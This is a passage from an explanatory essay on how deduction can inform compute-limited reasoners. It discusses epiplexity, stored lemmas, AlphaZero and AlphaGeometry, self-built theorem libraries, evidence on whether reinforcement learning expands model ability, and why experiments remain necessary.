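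D'Agostino and Floridi look instead at how much computation it takes to reach a conclusion. Suppose the boiler's owner knows that either the pump has lost power or a valve is stuck, and that either fault stops the tank from filling. To conclude that the tank is not filling, she supposes that the pump has lost power and draws the conclusion, then supposes that the pump hasn't lost power and draws the same conclusion. Neither supposition is among her premises. D'Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions "virtual information".

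On their account, reasoning that needs no suppositions is uninformative, and a program can do it in time proportional to the square of the input's length. Allowing suppositions within suppositions yields more conclusions but takes longer. With any fixed limit on the number of nested levels, the reasoning still takes polynomial time, but unless P = NP, no fixed limit is enough to reach every valid conclusion. So deduction can inform a reasoner with limited time, though an idealised, logically omniscient reasoner would learn nothing from it.

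### Information for a reasoner with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build the time limit into the measure itself in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Take some data X and consider every program P that can predict it within a set time. Describing the data with such a program takes two parts, the program itself and whatever it fails to predict. Choose the program that minimises the total:

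|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of that program, |P|, is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The second term measures the part that looks random to such a learner.

With this measure, computation can create information. A good pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit key into a million bits. A reader with unlimited time could work out the key, so for them the output contains little more than 256 bits. For a reader with realistic limits, it contains about a million bits of noise and almost no structure. (This assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.)

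Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

- With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, and there was nothing more to learn.
- With rule 30, they made no progress.
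- With rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computation, and extracted by far the most structure.

All three rules are equally short, and applying them takes the same amount of computation.

The experiment suggests which theorems might be worth training on, although it did not involve theorems itself. The endless conjunctions in an exhaustive list resemble the output of rule 15, and the factors of large random products resemble the output of rule 30. A learner would benefit most from theorems in between, with patterns it can learn but could not quickly work out for itself.

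A second theory from 2026 measures how much one party needs to tell another who can reason. In *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon’s information theory*, Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues (2026), most of them at IBM, imagine that Alice sends Bob a message so that he can prove some statement. Say there are 1,000 possible situations, that what Alice knows is true in 150 of them, and that Bob needs to prove something true in 500. Their formula gives these approximate costs:

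- Sending the exact statement Bob has to prove takes 1,000 bits.
- Sending everything Alice knows takes 610.
- The cheapest message from which Bob can prove the statement takes 507.

The last takes the least communication because Alice may send any statement that follows from what she knows and implies what Bob needs, so she can pick one that is easy to encode. Bob can then usually prove more than he had to.

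However, the theory counts only the bits sent and ignores the computation Bob needs to make deductions. Anything he could derive still gives him zero bits of information, as in the scandal of deduction. The theory also covers only finite sets of possible situations. Epiplexity is the more relevant measure for an AI whose reasoning takes compute.

### How a conclusion becomes a skill

Storing a theorem saves the work of proving it again. If 50 later proofs need a 1,000-step lemma, deriving it each time takes 50,000 steps. Proving it once and storing it takes 1,050 steps, 1,000 for the proof and one for each use. If the reasoner is limited to 1,500 steps per proof, storage also changes what it can prove. A theorem that needs the lemma and 600 further steps takes 1,600 steps from scratch, which exceeds the limit, but only 601 with the lemma stored.

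Training on verified proofs works differently. The model does not look anything up, but becomes more likely to choose moves like those that succeeded before. Take a model that picks a good move 80% of the time, and suppose that training raises this to 90%:

| Length of proof | Chance of success at 80% | Chance of success at 90% | Reduction in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 11% | 35% | about 3 times |
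| 50 steps | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 194 | about 360 times |

The same improvement per step is worth far more on long proofs. It also lets the model prove harder theorems, which it can then train on. The checker matters here because a model that trained on its own false proofs would learn to repeat the mistakes. (Deductive closure training, described earlier, faces this danger with ordinary facts.)

A stored lemma can help any prover that reads it, whereas training changes only the model being trained. In effect, training uses proofs the old model could already have found to produce a stronger model.

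### Chess and geometry from the rules alone

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is still the standard example of skill learned from rules alone. It started with the rules of chess and no human games. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning, and a tree search used these estimates to choose better moves. The network then trained on the search's choices and the results of the games. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on about 5,000 specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

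Everything AlphaZero learned about chess openings and the value of pieces depends only on the rules, which fit on a page. Finzi and colleagues point out that, under older theories of information, the program appears to have learned almost nothing. But AlphaZero's knowledge consists of estimates, not theorems, and it did not prove the result of any opening. In 2022 and 2023, researchers showed the danger of relying on such estimates when they found a strategy that beat KataGo, a Go program trained in a similar way, in more than 97% of games, although weak players could beat the strategy itself. DeepMind's AlphaProof later applied the same kind of search as AlphaZero to proofs in Lean.

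AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, learned directly from deductive closures. Its makers generated about a billion random diagrams. For each one, a program derived every fact it could using its rules of geometry, then traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram needed to prove it. Some proofs needed points that were not in the theorem's statement. For instance, a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles may use the midpoint of the third side. Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, nine million of which used such extra points.

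A language model trained on these proofs learned to suggest extra points. On a new problem, the deduction program first derives everything it can. If that does not solve the problem, the model adds a point and the program tries again. On 30 Olympiad problems, the deduction program solved 14 alone, 18 with human-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the trained model. The best earlier method had solved 10.

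This is good evidence that more theorems can make a system more capable. The deduction program had already derived everything it could from each diagram, so running it longer would not have helped with the problems it failed. The model had learned what to add to a diagram from millions of others. In early 2025, AlphaGeometry 2 raised the success rate on a larger set of 50 problems from 54% to 84%. That summer, general language models reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad while writing ordinary prose, so special training on diagrams was no longer necessary at that level.

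### A library grown from three axioms

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) tested stored lemmas almost in isolation in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*. Their program started with modus ponens and three axioms. Writing → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", these are:

1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
3. (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The program keeps a stack of formulas. Each move either puts an axiom on the stack or applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. Whenever the stack holds just one formula, the moves so far are a proof of it. The program usually fails to prove its target theorem, but it trains on whatever it did prove, as if that had been the target.

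After each of the first five rounds, it added some of its theorems to a library, and each one then counted as a single move. To choose them, it first discarded theorems that were special cases of others, then favored those that were hard for it to prove again. Minimo, the program that invents its own exercises, rates conjectures by a similar standard. The final library had 38 theorems.

Each attempt could last at most seven moves, so the library's contribution can be calculated. Seven moves are enough to put four axioms on the stack and apply modus ponens three times. These moves can come in five orders, with three choices for each axiom, giving 5 × 3⁴ = 405 possible proofs. Including shorter proofs, the total is 471. With 38 library theorems as well as the axioms, it is about 14 million. The program found tens of thousands of theorems, so it needed the library for nearly all of them.

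It also proved nine of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved seven when it had to use the same three axioms. The difference is small, and GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the new program had made over a million attempts in training.

More importantly, the library helped other provers. GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5 proved more of the textbook problems when Ota and colleagues put the 38 theorems in the prompt. One problem that GPT-5 could solve only with this help was A → (¬A → B). It used two library theorems, and they can be combined like this:

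1. The library contains ¬A → (A → B).
2. From this, another library theorem gives A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)).
3. By axiom 2, it follows that (A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B)).
4. Axiom 1 supplies A → (¬A → A), so modus ponens gives A → (¬A → B).

The library theorem in line 1 is the goal with its two conditions swapped, so part of the benefit may come from theorems that nearly state the goal. The experiment compared the 38 theorems only with having no lemmas, so it does not show that they are better than 38 theorems chosen in some other way. It produced no new mathematics, because a four-row truth table settles this problem and Hao Wang's program of 1960 proved hundreds like it. The experiment is valuable because it shows that a library one system built from axioms can help a quite different system.

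### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Most reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds ability or only draws out what the "base" model, the model before this training, already had. If the base model could have found the same proofs with more attempts, they were already part of its overhang.

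In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as attempts increased. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

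Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt but lower it over many attempts. In an invented example, the base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 60% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3% to 30%. With 256 attempts, it falls from about 96% to 50%, because the trained model never solves B.

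A model can also reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Two studies from late 2026 found that training can improve a model's answers without expanding the set of problems it can solve in many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its first-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems than the trained one when each had 64 attempts.

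One cause is that the usual training method teaches the model nothing when every attempt at a problem fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The method compares each attempt's score with its group's average, so when every score is zero, there are no differences to learn from. With groups of eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives a signal in about one group in 13. For a problem it solves 0.01% of the time, the figure is about one group in 1,250.

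Cai and colleagues got around this by having a stronger model write worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit in each round. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models' share, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But some of that improvement came from the stronger model, so the student did not deduce it all from what it already held. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning.

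Other researchers think ordinary reinforcement learning can add ability in the right conditions. In 2025 a group at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual, on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the base model always failed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training matters. Reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable if it had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but when reinforcement learning came first, the model also solved more problems within 32 attempts.

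In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with several dependent steps. The model had to search for one fact and use it to search for a second, as in the two-hop questions. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. Of the six questions that only one model solved, the trained model solved five. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

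Other experiments also found gains on problems made of several parts:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the first one's answer. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 69%, compared with 40% after training on single problems.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The models could then handle more numbers and new arrangements of the calculation.
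- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learned to solve longer chains only if they had first seen some worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement did not help, even though the models could do each part separately.

These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, because how reliably a model solves the parts of a problem determines whether it can feasibly solve the whole. A model that gets each part right half the time solves a ten-part problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and a 100-part problem about once in 10^30. If training raises the rate to 90%, it solves them about once in three attempts and once in 38,000. A test on single parts would show only better reliability, even though the same training had made the 100-part problem feasible.

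A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce nearly any proof, as the British Museum algorithm could by exhaustive search. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. For ordinary mathematics problems and a few hundred attempts, the evidence mostly suggests that training draws out abilities the base model already had. For long chains of reasoning, training can improve results so much that this description is no longer useful.

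Training also benefits from knowing which answers are correct. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared rewarding correct answers with only reinforcing answers to which the model already gave high probability. The second method gave only limited gains. For proofs, a checker can determine which answers are correct by computation alone.

All these experiments used fairly small open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the systems that solved the open problems of 2026.

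### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

A theorem can directly help with another task that needs it. For example, the step sizes that Google DeepMind's agent found could help anyone who uses that optimisation method. But most theorems have no such use.

The broader hope is that practice at proving things improves reasoning in general. Evidence from formal proof is scarce, so the best evidence comes from models trained on ordinary mathematics problems. Huan, Li and colleagues tested about 20 models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most had improved at mathematics without improving much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also got better at other subjects, while those trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at them.

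Zhai and colleagues found no transfer in the other direction. After training on searches, the model still solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems. Finzi and colleagues report that data with higher epiplexity tends to give better results on tasks outside the training data, but they warn that it does not guarantee this for any particular task. The structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to the new task.

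A system that trains on millions of new theorems will probably get better at proving similar ones. It may also get somewhat better at checking its own reasoning in other subjects, but nobody has shown that this effect keeps growing with the number of theorems.

### Facts that deduction cannot supply

A system can't settle a statement by valid argument from what it holds if the statement is true in one possible world that fits everything it holds and false in another. The boiler's owner can deduce what happens if the pump has lost power, but someone has to look at the pump to find out whether it has. Only a trial could show which patients with Raynaud's syndrome benefit from fish oil.

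People disagree about how many facts a good enough reasoner needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that very few may be enough, because people use their evidence inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Each bit of evidence can at best halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so 100 bits could pick out one hypothesis among 2^100, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

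Einstein's example gives this some support. He developed general relativity with few new experiments, mostly by working out what known facts implied. Lastras and colleagues recall a similar idea from Richard Feynman, who proposed that if all scientific knowledge were lost, the one sentence to pass on should be that all things are made of atoms that move constantly, attract each other at a short distance and repel each other when squeezed together. Feynman believed that anyone who thought about this sentence could learn a great deal from it, though Lastras and colleagues add that the person would also need experiments.

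Most of the bits in the webcam footage don't help to decide between Newton's theory and relativity. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. For an apple falling one metre, that is about a nanometre, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. Nobody could therefore tell the two theories apart from the footage, however long they thought about it. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider relativity, which is possible, but it would need better measurements to know that relativity was true. Astronomers had such a measurement in the orbit of Mercury, though they needed many decades of observation to establish that it differed slightly from Newton's predictions.

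Critics of the idea reply that experiments set the pace of progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point about biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), noting that cells and animals take a fixed time to grow and that some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He still thought AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, partly because better reasoning would help researchers choose and design better experiments.

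Both views can be right about different parts of the work. If a project spends 40% of its time on thought and 60% on experiments, instant thought makes it only 1.67 times as fast. Better thought can save more time by making some experiments unnecessary. Suppose one of ten candidate drugs works, and researchers have to test them one at a time in year-long trials. Testing them in a random order takes 5.5 years on average. A system that narrowed the list to two would cut the average to 1.5 years, and one that picked the right drug immediately would still need a year-long trial to confirm it.
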